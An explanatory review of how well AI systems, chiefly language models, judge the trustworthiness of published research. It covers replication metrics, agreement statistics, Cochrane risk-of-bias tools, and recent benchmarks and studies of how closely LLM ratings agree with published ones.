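# Can AI systems reliably judge the trustworthiness of published scientific findings?

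## What makes a finding trustworthy, and how judgments of it are scored

An appraisal of a published scientific finding is a judgment of how trustworthy it is. Peer reviewers make appraisals when they advise a journal on a manuscript, and medical researchers make them when they decide how much weight to give a clinical trial in a summary of the evidence. AI systems now make them too, when they rate trials for bias, forecast which findings would hold up in a new study, write referee reports and rerun published analyses.

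A doctor, a civil servant or a journalist may face a decision that depends on a paper's result but have no way to check it, because the data are not public, the methods are unfamiliar, or a new study would take years. They can ask an appraiser, human or machine, for a verdict. The reader is then the verdict's overseer, the person who has to accept or reject it. A good track record is the obvious reason to accept, but the overseer can learn little from it without knowing what "trustworthy" meant in the test and where the right answers came from.

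### What "trustworthy" can mean

Trustworthiness covers at least five properties. Three of them concern whether a result can be obtained again, and researchers long used their names interchangeably. The definitions here follow *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), from the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that promotes openness in research. A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. It is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. It is replicable if testing the same question on new data gives a similar result.

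A study is at high risk of bias if something in its design or conduct probably pushed the result systematically away from the truth. For instance, a clinical trial is at high risk if doctors could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, or if many more patients dropped out of one arm than the other. Finally, a paper contains an error if its conclusion depends on a mistake in arithmetic, code or reasoning.

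A finding can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a psychologist tests 40 students and finds that a short writing exercise raises their marks, but the result is due to chance. Anyone with the data file and the code will get the published number, so the finding is reproducible. Other sensible analyses will probably agree, because the luck is in the data, not the analysis. If a second psychologist then tries the exercise on new students and sees no effect, the finding has failed to replicate, even though the paper may contain no mistake that a careful reader could find. A flawed finding can also replicate. If patients in a trial know that they are getting the new drug and report feeling better for that reason, every repetition of the trial with the same flaw will tend to show the same inflated benefit.

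Whether a finding can be reproduced may depend on whether the analysis starts from the final dataset or the raw data. Sixty-seven teams working with the Institute for Replication, a network that reruns published analyses, tried to reproduce 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 58.2% of the articles were fully reproducible when teams started from the final dataset. When teams started from the raw data, the figure fell to 28.4%, and 37.3% of the articles did not reproduce at all. The problems arose before the final analysis, in cleaning the data, excluding participants and constructing variables. An appraiser who reruns only the last script is therefore checking only the part that is easier to reproduce.

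### How often findings hold up

The broadest recent measurement of the problem is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which ran from 2019 to 2026 and was funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, across fields from psychology and economics to criminology and education. Two teams collected people's forecasts of which claims would replicate, and these were reasonably accurate. Three other teams built automated forecasters, which were not consistently effective. Other groups reran, reanalysed or replicated subsets of the papers. The main results appeared in three papers in *Nature* in April 2026, and the Center for Open Science summarises the rates they reported.

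Miske and colleagues, who led the reproducibility work, found that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers they could test, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. The share that reproduced precisely was 77% when the original authors had released both data and code, but 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census files.

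*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) tested robustness by taking one claim from each of 100 studies and giving the data behind it to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods. Only 34% of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.20. The analysts' conclusions matched the original more often than their effect sizes did, with 74% of the reanalyses supporting the original conclusion, 24% finding no effect or being inconclusive, and 2% pointing the opposite way.

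Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 164 papers, using either new data or existing data that the original study had not used. 49% succeeded by the most common criterion, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

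*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), a separate project in the same issue of *Nature*, found that 72% of significant estimates in those two fields stayed significant, with the same sign, under reanalysis. The median reanalysed effect was 99% of its published size, whereas in SCORE new data cut the typical effect by more than half. This contrast is only tentative evidence, because the two projects covered different papers, but like the case of the 40 students, it suggests that much of what is wrong with a finding may be impossible to detect from the original data alone.

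The Center for Open Science reports that reproducibility, robustness and replicability correlated only modestly with one another in SCORE, and that no discipline came out ahead on all three. An appraiser therefore has little reason to run only the test that takes the least effort and assume that a paper that does well on it will do well on the others. Newer papers may do better, since many journals have tightened their rules on sharing since 2018. In the *Psychological Science* project, the final datasets were fully available for about three-quarters of the articles, compared with 24% in SCORE, yet most of those articles still did not fully reproduce from raw data.

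### Where the right answers come from

Scoring an appraiser requires a reference standard, which is a set of judgments or outcomes treated as correct. Evaluators have used expert judgments, known errors and replication outcomes, but each has a weakness that limits what we can conclude from a score.

Expert judgment, mostly by Cochrane reviewers, is the usual standard for risk of bias. Cochrane is an international organisation whose reviews collect and weigh the trials on a medical question. Its reviewers rate each trial on several domains, such as randomisation, blinding (whether people knew who was getting which treatment) and missing data. Some trials appear in more than one review, so their ratings can be compared to see whether experts agree. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials*, found 78 such trials in reviews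 on hypertension, all rated with RoB 1, the older of Cochrane's two rating tools. The overall ratings matched for 56.4% of the trials. This somewhat overstates agreement, because about nine in ten of the matches were trials rated high risk overall by both reviews. Yao and colleagues gave a trial that rating if any single domain was high risk, so two review teams could match overall while objecting to different things.

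Agreement on individual domains ranged from 23.5% for random sequence generation to 94.9% for blinding of outcome assessors. The low figure is based on 51 trials and is probably not typical, because Yao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 1,604 trials that found 81% agreement on the same domain. They attribute most disagreements to review teams extracting different information from the same trial, and only a minority to teams judging similar text differently.

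Other comparisons support this. In physical therapy, *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (2014) compared Cochrane reviewers' overall ratings with those of an outside panel and found a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The largest group of disagreements was 45 trials that the Cochrane reviewers rated "high" risk and the panel rated "unclear", which suggests that much of the disagreement was over how to treat incomplete reporting.

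Raters still disagree when they use Cochrane's revised tool, RoB 2. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters applied it to 70 trials, and their agreement was 0.16 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters. Part of the difficulty is that a dispute over one domain can change the verdict on the whole trial. The overall rating equals the least favourable domain rating unless the reviewers override it with a justification, according to *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024). Written guidance seems to help. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (2022) found better agreement after the raters had practised on five studies and drawn up instructions for the condition in question.

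Even agreement among experts would not show that a rating is correct, because they can agree on one that their own manual rules out. *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* compared the ratings of 10,103 trials with the Cochrane Handbook's instructions and found that about 12% did not follow them. So if an AI system differs from a Cochrane team on a third of trials, it may be wrong about those trials, or it may differ no more than a second Cochrane team would. Distinguishing these possibilities requires at least a comparison with how often humans agree with each other on the same trials and domains.

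Known errors are a firmer basis for scoring. A researcher plants a mistake in a sound paper, such as a reversed inference or an impossible sample size, and counts how many reviewers notice it. Nobody can dispute that the mistake is there, but the researcher chose it, and it may be cruder than the mistakes scientists make by accident. The paper may also have faults of its own, so when a reviewer raises a problem that nobody planted, an expert must again judge whether it is real.

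Errors that authors have confirmed in a correction or retraction are at least real, but they are a biased sample because they include only errors that someone has already found. An overseer has more to fear from the errors that nobody has found. The retraction notice may also have been in a language model's training text, in which case a right answer shows memory rather than detection.

Replication outcomes seem the most attractive standard because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. The first difficulty is defining success. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* notes that "agreement" between two studies can mean anything from identical numbers to matching conclusions. The SCORE project computed 13 criteria, and the share of successful replications ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion, with a median of 49.3%. Lakens (2026), in *There are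 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects that a median across answers to different questions is not meaningful. Lakens argues that a replication exists to check whether the original claim survives, so it should use the inferential rule behind that claim. If the original researchers rejected "no effect" at a set error rate, the replication should test whether one can do so again. If they also made the effect's size part of the claim, it should test whether the two sizes differ meaningfully. On this view, the other 11 criteria are legitimate statistics that answer other questions.

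This is a good argument about which question to ask, but van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, conclude that a single replication often contains too little data to answer it. They calculated how several of the criteria perform at the sample sizes in SCORE, where the median was 218 for original studies and 556 for replications. The usual significance criterion worked well when true correlations were 0.3 or more, but when the true correlation was 0.1 in both studies, it needed a replication with about 2,200 participants. Other criteria fail in other ways. One counts a replication as successful if the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, but a large replication has such a narrow interval that it often excludes the original estimate even when the true effect is identical in both studies.

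By a standard power calculation, a replication with 556 participants has roughly a 65% chance of a significant result when the true correlation is 0.1, which is about the typical effect in SCORE's replications. About a third of real effects of that size would be recorded as failures. When there is no real effect, a replication would succeed only 2.5% of the time, so a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. If half the effects in a set were real and of this size and the other half were zero, an appraiser who knew the truth about every claim would match the replication outcomes only about four times in five. A forecaster who scores 75 or 80% against such outcomes may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

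For the same reason, SCORE's 49% does not mean the other 51% of findings are false. When van Aert and colleagues pooled each original study with its replication, they rejected "no effect" for 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, depending on the method.

### How to score an appraiser against the standard

Suppose the reference standard marks 10 of 100 trials as high risk. An appraiser also flags 10 trials, 5 of which the reference standard marks as high risk. Sensitivity is the share of high-risk trials that the appraiser flags, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. Specificity is the share of the remaining trials that the appraiser does not flag, here 85 out of 90, or 94%. Precision is the share of the appraiser's flags that are correct, here 5 out of 10, or 50%.

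Precision is the measure that matters most to an overseer who has just received a warning, and it depends heavily on how common the problem is. If 50 of the 100 trials were high risk and the appraiser kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 25 of them correctly and about 3 others wrongly, and precision would rise to about 90%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary papers, where errors are rarer.

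The appraiser and the reference standard in this example agree on 90 trials out of 100: the 5 that both flag and the 85 that neither does. That sounds impressive until one notices that an appraiser who never flagged anything would also agree on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Treat the two as raters who each flag 10% of trials at random. Both would flag the same trial 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% of trials by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that there could be:

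kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The appraiser who never flags anything has an observed agreement and a chance agreement of 90% each, so kappa is 0. Researchers conventionally call kappa values between about 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and values above 0.8 "almost perfect".

The same raw agreement can give quite different kappas because chance agreement depends on how the ratings are spread. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* gives an example from physical therapy trials. Pairs of Cochrane reviews agreed 66.7% of the time on both selective reporting and "other sources of bias", but kappa was 0.450 for the first and 0.314 for the second. On allocation concealment (whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment), the reviews agreed 90.4% of the time, nearly the same as in the worked example, but kappa was 0.818 instead of 0.44.

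Some statisticians think that kappa is too low when nearly all ratings fall in one category, and prefer Gwet's AC (agreement coefficient), which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of trials that the raters flag. Here that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, so Gwet's AC is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. The same 100 pairs of ratings give a kappa of 0.44. Both values are calculated correctly, but a reader who compares a kappa from one study with a Gwet's AC from another can be badly misled.

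These measures suit yes-or-no verdicts, but appraisers who forecast replication usually give a probability, which researchers mostly score with two other measures. One is AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated has a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a forecaster who assigns 52% to every claim that replicates and 51% to every claim that fails has an AUC of 1, though an overseer would learn almost nothing from seeing just one of those forecasts.

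The Brier score takes the probabilities at face value. For each claim one takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and squares it; the score is the average over all claims, and lower is better. As the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* explains, the score has three components, which combine like this:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

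Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that replicate. It equals that share multiplied by the share that fail, so it is largest, at 0.25, when half the claims replicate. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that do not. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed replication rates.

Suppose that 50 of 100 claims replicate. A forecaster gives 80% to half of the claims and 20% to the other half, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second replicate. Uncertainty is 0.25. Each group's rate lies 0.2 from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Each forecast lies 0.1 from its group's rate, so calibration error is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22. If the forecaster had grouped the claims in the same way but given 95% and 5%, calibration error would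 have been 0.0625 and the score 0.27. The AUC is 0.70 in both cases. Answering 50% to every claim would score 0.25, so overconfidence alone is enough to make the forecaster score worse than that.

A forecaster who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, the square of the 0.5 gap between the forecast and either outcome, so 0.25 is the usual baseline for a forecaster with no information. This baseline is fair when about half the claims replicate, as in the three rounds of the Center for Open Science's challenge, where the replication rates were 52%, 55% and 46% and uncertainty stayed between 0.247 and 0.249. It can be too easy to beat when the replication rate is further from half. If only 30% of claims replicate, a forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.21 without reading any of the papers.

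## How automated risk-of-bias tools work

To rate a clinical trial for risk of bias, a reviewer looks for particular facts in the trial's report and bases a judgment on them. Automated tools do some or all of this work. Following one trial through the procedure by hand makes it easier to see where the tools can go wrong.

### Rating one trial by hand

*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) quotes from the report of a trial that gave children with asthma either a steroid or a placebo nasal spray. One of the trial's results was the children's scores on a questionnaire about asthma control. RoB 2 applies to one result at a time, so a reviewer who also wanted the trial's data on, say, nasal symptoms would need a second assessment. The reviewer must also choose between the effect of being assigned the spray and the effect of using it as instructed. Most reviews address the effect of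 assignment, according to the Cochrane Handbook chapter by Higgins and colleagues, and so does this example.

For that effect, RoB 2 has 22 signalling questions in five domains. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". "Probably yes" has the same consequences as "yes", but shows that the reviewer relied on judgment rather than firm evidence. Some questions apply only after certain answers to earlier ones; otherwise, the reviewer marks them "not applicable".

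Domain 1 is the randomisation process. The reviewer answers whether the order of assignment was random, whether it stayed hidden until each child had enrolled, and whether differences between the groups at the start suggest that something went wrong. In the nasal-spray trial, an independent pharmacy kept a computer-generated list that neither the investigators nor the participants could see, so the first two answers are "yes". Suppose the groups also looked alike at the start. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, map the answers to a proposed rating like this:

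| Assignment hidden? | Other answers | Proposed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Order random or no information; no sign of a problem at the start | Low risk |
| Yes | Order not random, or groups differ suspiciously | Some concerns |
| No information | No sign of a problem at the start | Some concerns |
| No information | Groups differ suspiciously | High risk |
| No | Any | High risk |

The nasal-spray trial is therefore at low risk in this domain. A 1948 trial of anticoagulants after heart attacks would be rated high risk. Patients admitted on odd dates received the new drug and those admitted on even dates received the usual treatment, so staff always knew what the next patient would get. The trial enrolled 589 patients on odd dates and 442 on even dates, which suggests investigators steered patients towards the new drug.

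Domain 2 covers departures from the intended treatment. The placebo spray looked identical to the real one, so the children and their carers probably did not know who was getting which. The reviewer can then skip three questions about departures and go straight to whether the analysis kept children in the groups they were assigned to. The details from this point on are invented to show the paths an assessment can take. Suppose the analysis did keep the children in their assigned groups, which makes domain 2 low risk.

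Domain 3 covers missing data. Suppose 12% of the children never returned the final questionnaire, and the report gives no evidence that this left the result unaffected. The reviewer then considers whether the missing scores could be related to why the children dropped out. They could, since a child whose asthma got worse might drop out. But if similar numbers left both groups for similar reasons, the reviewer may decide that the dropouts were probably unrelated to the scores, and the rating is "some concerns". If they were probably related, the rating is "high".

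Domain 4 covers measurement of the outcome. The children assess the outcome themselves by filling in the questionnaire, and they did not know which treatment they received, so the risk is low. If they had known, the rating would have been at least "some concerns", though knowing the treatment usually makes no difference for an outcome like death. Domain 5 covers whether the researchers picked the reported result from several they had calculated. Suppose they followed a plan written before they saw the data. The risk is then low.

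The overall rating is "some concerns" because of domain 3 alone. Concerns in several domains can also add up to "high" if together they substantially lower the reviewer's confidence. The reviewer can override the proposed domain and overall ratings. According to Chintalapati and colleagues, a trained reviewer takes more than 30 minutes per trial report.

RoB 1, which dates from 2008, has no signalling questions, no rules for turning answers into ratings, and no set procedure for an overall rating. The reviewer reads the report and directly rates each domain "low", "high" or "unclear". *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) lists seven domains: generating the random sequence, concealing it, blinding participants and staff, blinding outcome assessors, incomplete data, selective reporting, and other bias. An automated tool using RoB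 1 therefore makes one classification per domain instead of working through the linked steps that RoB 2 requires.

### From trained classifiers to prompted language models

RobotReviewer, which Iain Marshall, Joël Kuiper and Byron Wallace described in 2016, was trained on Cochrane's database of reviews to give RoB 1 ratings. Cochrane reviewers had already rated thousands of trials, so nobody had to label papers specially for the tool. *RoBuster* (Dhrangadhariya and colleagues, 2026) calls this method distant supervision, which means training on labels that people made for another purpose. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset contained 12,808 trials and that the classifier was a support vector machine, a statistical method that learns to separate categories by weighting features of a text, such as its words. For a new trial, RobotReviewer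 rated several domains and picked out sentences that supported each rating.

Because the classifier learned from Cochrane reviewers' past ratings, it also learned any inconsistency in how they rated similar trials. Its makers couldn't simply switch it to RoB 2, because a classifier of this kind needs many existing ratings to learn from. Dhrangadhariya and colleagues cite a rise in the use of RoB 2 from zero in 2019 to only 24.1% in 2022.

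The user gives a general-purpose language model the text of the paper, the criteria for a domain and a prompt describing the task, instead of training it on thousands of rated trials. Li and colleagues split the task for each RoB 1 domain into two steps. The model first finds the sentences that describe, for example, how the researchers generated the random sequence, and then judges whether the method was adequate.

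Results can depend heavily on the prompt's wording, so Li and colleagues had software write it. For each domain, they supplied 18 training examples and 12 validation examples, divided evenly among "low", "high" and "unclear". One model rated the examples, another reviewed its mistakes and proposed better instructions, and a search procedure kept the most promising versions. The final prompt is ordinary text that anyone can read and reuse, but five runs with identical settings produced different prompts.

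ROBoto2, built by Chintalapati and colleagues, works through RoB 2 one signalling question at a time. It splits the paper into paragraphs and converts each paragraph, and the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then retrieves the three paragraphs whose numbers are most similar to the question's. A language model receives the question, Cochrane's guidance on how to answer it and those three paragraphs, and returns an answer with an explanation. The user sees all of this and can change the answer, rewrite the explanation or add other paragraphs. Ordinary code then applies Cochrane's flowcharts to the final answers to produce the ratings.

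The retrieval step can miss the relevant passage, so the model never sees it. When ROBoto2 searched for evidence on whether carers in the nasal-spray trial knew who was getting the drug, the first paragraph it found described the identical placebo, but the other two were only about asthma scores. In tests on trials where experts had marked the relevant passage, the top three paragraphs included that passage 45.5% of the time. Models that can take in a long text avoid this problem by reading the whole paper, and the best model that Chintalapati and colleagues tested did better when given the whole paper.

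Experts who used ROBoto2 to assess 276 child health trials replaced 42.4% of the model's answers. The model was GPT-3.5, which was already dated when the experts did this work in early 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. It does show that the experts were willing to disagree with the model, but Chintalapati and colleagues did not measure how many wrong answers the experts accepted because the model had suggested them.

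### Testing the chain of steps

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues published LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark that tests both whether language models reach the right rating and whether they follow the procedure. It has 860 trials and 14,820 queries. The RoB 2 part covers 201 trials, with 626 expert assessments of individual results, and asks the model all 22 signalling questions for each assessment. The RoB 1 part has 1,048 items from 659 trials, and each item includes an expert's rating and the sentences the expert quoted to support it. Huang and colleagues tested ten models, four proprietary and six with downloadable weights. All ten are older than the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

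The benchmark has four measures, and three of them compare the model with itself instead of with the experts:

- Atomic consistency covers the ten questions that apply only after certain earlier answers. It is the share of cases in which the model marks such a question "not applicable" exactly when its own earlier answers require that. A model can score 100% while getting the facts of the trial wrong.
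- Domain consistency is the share of domain ratings that match what fixed rules would produce from the model's own answers.
- Aggregation consistency is the share of overall ratings that equal the worst domain rating.
- Evidential faithfulness uses the RoB 1 part, and checks whether the model's rating goes together with the sentences that the experts quoted.

Huang and colleagues also report how often a model is consistent from end to end, with no deviation anywhere in the RoB 2 chain. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on this:

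| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic consistency | 98.88% | 68.18–98.88% |
| Domain consistency | 87.61% | 51.39–87.61% |
| Aggregation consistency | 99.64% | 94.24–100% |
| Consistent end to end | 45.13% | 0–45.13% |
| Blind guess rate | 35.50% | 31.58–48.28% |
| Reasoning failure rate | 18.63% | 18.63–40.05% |

The last two rows are the measures of evidential faithfulness. Both depend on the overlap between the sentences the model cites and those the expert quoted. Overlap is the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The "blind guess" rate is the share of all items that the model rates correctly with an overlap below 0.8. The "reasoning failure" rate is the share of items with an overlap of at least 0.8 that the model rates incorrectly.

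"Blind guess" is too strong a name for what this measures. If the expert quoted one sentence and the model cites that sentence plus another, the overlap is 0.5 and a correct rating counts as a guess. When the expert quoted three sentences or fewer, only an exact match passes. Gemini 3 Flash's blind guess rate was 3.1% with the overlap threshold at 0.1 and 46.5% with it at 0.9. The rate has to rise with the threshold, whatever the model is doing, so the rise alone doesn't support Huang and colleagues' inference that models fall back on what they learned in training.

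Their own example of a blind guess is also unconvincing. In a trial of treatments for a blistering skin disease, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rated the risk from incomplete data as low. It cited sentences about how the researchers filled in missing data and which patients they analysed. The expert had quoted only a sentence about the plan to recruit 256 patients, which seems less relevant.

Reasoning failures are harder to explain away, because the model cited nearly the same evidence as the expert but reached a different rating. Some may be reasonable disagreements. For a diabetes drug trial, both the model and the expert cited the statement that the study was open-label, meaning participants knew their treatment. The model rated the risk high and the expert rated it low, perhaps because the study measured cells in the blood, and knowing one's treatment is unlikely to change those.

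### How small errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. A model that answers each of 22 questions correctly 99% of the time would get a whole assessment right 80% of the time, since 0.99²² ≈ 0.80. At 95% per question, this falls to 32%. To get 95% of assessments entirely right, the model would need to answer about 99.8% of questions correctly.

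The same calculation shows where Gemini 3.1 Pro lost its consistency. Ten conditional questions at 98.88% each give 0.9888¹⁰ = 0.89, and Huang and colleagues found that the model handled all ten consistently in 88.99% of assessments. So small slips on these questions explain a loss of about 11 percentage points. The larger loss comes from the five domain ratings:

0.951 × 0.585 × 0.879 × 0.975 × 0.991 = 0.47

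This product is close to the 46.75% of assessments in which all five ratings matched the model's answers. The second number, for departures from the intended treatment, is much lower than the rest, and without it the product would be 0.81. Most of the fall from 98.88% to 45.13% therefore comes from this one domain, although Huang and colleagues describe it as errors compounding.

Some of the weakness in domain 2 may come from the benchmark. Huang and colleagues give an example of a domain-level failure in which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that participants and carers knew the treatment, that the trial setting caused no departures from it, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the domain low risk, but the benchmark's rule required "some concerns". Under the guidance by Higgins and colleagues, however, only departures caused by the trial setting matter for the effect of assignment. With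 none of these and an appropriate analysis, "low" appears to be the right rating. If so, the benchmark penalises models on many unblinded trials for following Cochrane's guidance.

Two smaller problems also make the 45.13% figure less reliable. The benchmark counts it as an error when a model rates a trial "high" overall because of concerns in several domains, though Cochrane allows this. Some of the published figures also conflict. In the main results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings for domain 5 match its answers 99.1% of the time, but a separate error count lists 174 mismatches in 554 assessments. The 45.13% figure is therefore better evidence that models can contradict themselves than of how often they do.

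Inconsistency matters less than wrong ratings, and an error at one step does not always change the final rating. In domain 1, for instance, answering "no information" instead of "yes" on whether the order was random makes no difference if the assignment was hidden and the groups looked alike. But errors that do change the overall rating tend to make it harsher, because it depends on the worst domain rating. If a trial deserves "low" in all five domains and a machine has a 10% chance of wrongly raising each rating, independently of the others, the trial has a 41% chance of losing its overall "low" rating (1 − 0.9⁵). Chintalapati and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Without human corrections, ROBoto2 rated 101 of the 276 trials as high risk, compared with 47 after experts reviewed the answers. The researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to answer "no information" when the paper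 contained the evidence.

### Computing the rating by fixed rules

Ordinary code can handle some steps of RoB 2 instead of a language model. It can decide which conditional questions apply, work out each domain rating from the answers, and take the worst domain rating as the overall rating. ROBoto2 uses code for the ratings. Handling all these steps in code makes all three kinds of inconsistency impossible, but it leaves open how much closer the ratings come to those of experts.

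Huang and colleagues tested this on eight of their models by comparing each model's direct domain ratings with ratings derived from its answers using fixed rules. The rules helped the weaker models a great deal. Qwen3 32B's agreement with the experts rose from 34.9% of ratings to 58.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 46.4% to 66.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement rose only from 67.9% to 70.8%, and GPT 5.1's hardly changed overall.

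Rules can also make a rating worse, because a wrong answer to a signalling question can lead to a wrong rating. In domain 2, GPT 5.1 matched the experts on 65.0% of ratings when it judged directly, but on only 45.7% when the rules set the rating from its answers. A model may judge a trial correctly overall and still answer one signalling question wrongly, though the possible mistake in the benchmark's domain 2 rules could also have lowered this score.

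Even perfect answers and correctly coded rules would not reproduce every expert rating, because reviewers can override the rating the rules give. For example, when a trial's randomisation looks sound but its groups differ substantially at the start, the rules give "some concerns", while Higgins and colleagues advise reviewers to investigate and allow either "low" or "high". Code cannot make that judgment, but it records which answer produced the rating, so an overseer who doubts a "high" rating can check that answer against the paper.

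## How accurate automated risk-of-bias ratings are

To measure an AI system's accuracy, researchers usually take trials that a published review has already rated, have the system rate them, and count the matches. Language models' scores on this test run from barely above chance to almost perfect. Much of the spread comes from differences in which version of the Cochrane tool the studies used, how much of each paper they showed the model, whose ratings they counted as correct, and which statistic they used to summarise the result.

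### Early results

Some of the highest accuracy figures come from an early study. In *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and Claude rate 30 trials using a modified version of the older Cochrane tool, and compared the ratings with a reference standard set by three experts. ChatGPT's ratings were correct 84.5% of the time and Claude's 89.5%. But in three domains, including missing data and selective reporting, the F1 score was below 0.50. F1 is high only when sensitivity and precision are both high, whereas accuracy can be high simply because problems are rare.

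GPT-4 did far worse with RoB 2. On 157 trials from 34 Cochrane reviews, its kappa for the overall rating was 0.11 with minimal instructions, 0.16 with extensive ones and 0.17 with a prompt designed to get the best ratings.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* that the modified tool depends on finding explicit statements in the text. RoB 2 also asks for judgments that no sentence in the paper settles, such as whether patients' health probably affected who dropped out. The better result was also the percentage of answers that matched a single panel's, while the worse one was a kappa for agreement with the ratings of many different review teams.

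### Tests since 2025

Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, drew one trial at random from each of 75 Cochrane reviews. They gave GPT-4o only the methods section and asked for RoB 1 ratings. Its overall rating matched the reviewers' for 50.7% of trials (kappa 0.22). On randomisation alone, agreement was 78.7% (kappa 0.54). This gap is unsurprising because a methods section normally describes the randomisation but cannot show how many patients dropped out. GPT-4o's "high" ratings were dependable, since reviewers agreed with 28 of the 30, but it missed nearly half of the 53 trials that reviewers had rated high risk, rating 13 "unclear" and 12 "low".

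In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 in spring 2025. They gave the models full papers, with protocols where they could get them, for 100 trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated with RoB 1 and another 100 that meta-analyses in leading medical journals had rated with RoB 2. Kappa for agreement with the published ratings was 0.27 to 0.39 for RoB 1 and 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2. These figures are not directly comparable, because the trials were different and the RoB 1 figure covers seven domains while the RoB 2 figure covers only the overall rating. Still, the RoB 2 results would be of little use to an overseer, because when a model rated a trial "high", the published review agreed only 31 to 50% of the time. The share of high-risk trials that the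 models found ranged from 5% for Gemini to 55% for o3.

Gandhi and colleagues took one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses and compared o3's RoB 2 ratings with those of the original reviewers and those of a new panel that had not seen the original ratings. The median kappa across the five domains and the overall rating was 0.33 against the panel and 0.14 against the original reviewers. o3 therefore appears much more accurate when the panel's ratings are used as the standard.

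Newer models have done better than older ones in at least two tests. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias* (Nagao and Kawakita, 2026) used 180 trials from reviews in an obstetrics journal. GPT-5 matched 60 to 62% of overall RoB 2 ratings, compared with 45% for GPT-4o and 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched 91% of overall ratings on 97 trials, compared with 74% for GPT-3.5.

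| Test | Model | Tool | Trials | Kappa against published ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | RoB 1 | 75 | 0.22 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | RoB 1 | 100 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | RoB 2 | 100 | 0.06–0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | RoB 2 | 50 | 0.14 |
| Nagao and Kawakita | GPT-5 | RoB 2 | 180 | 0.36–0.40 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 | RoB 2 | 97 | 0.78 |

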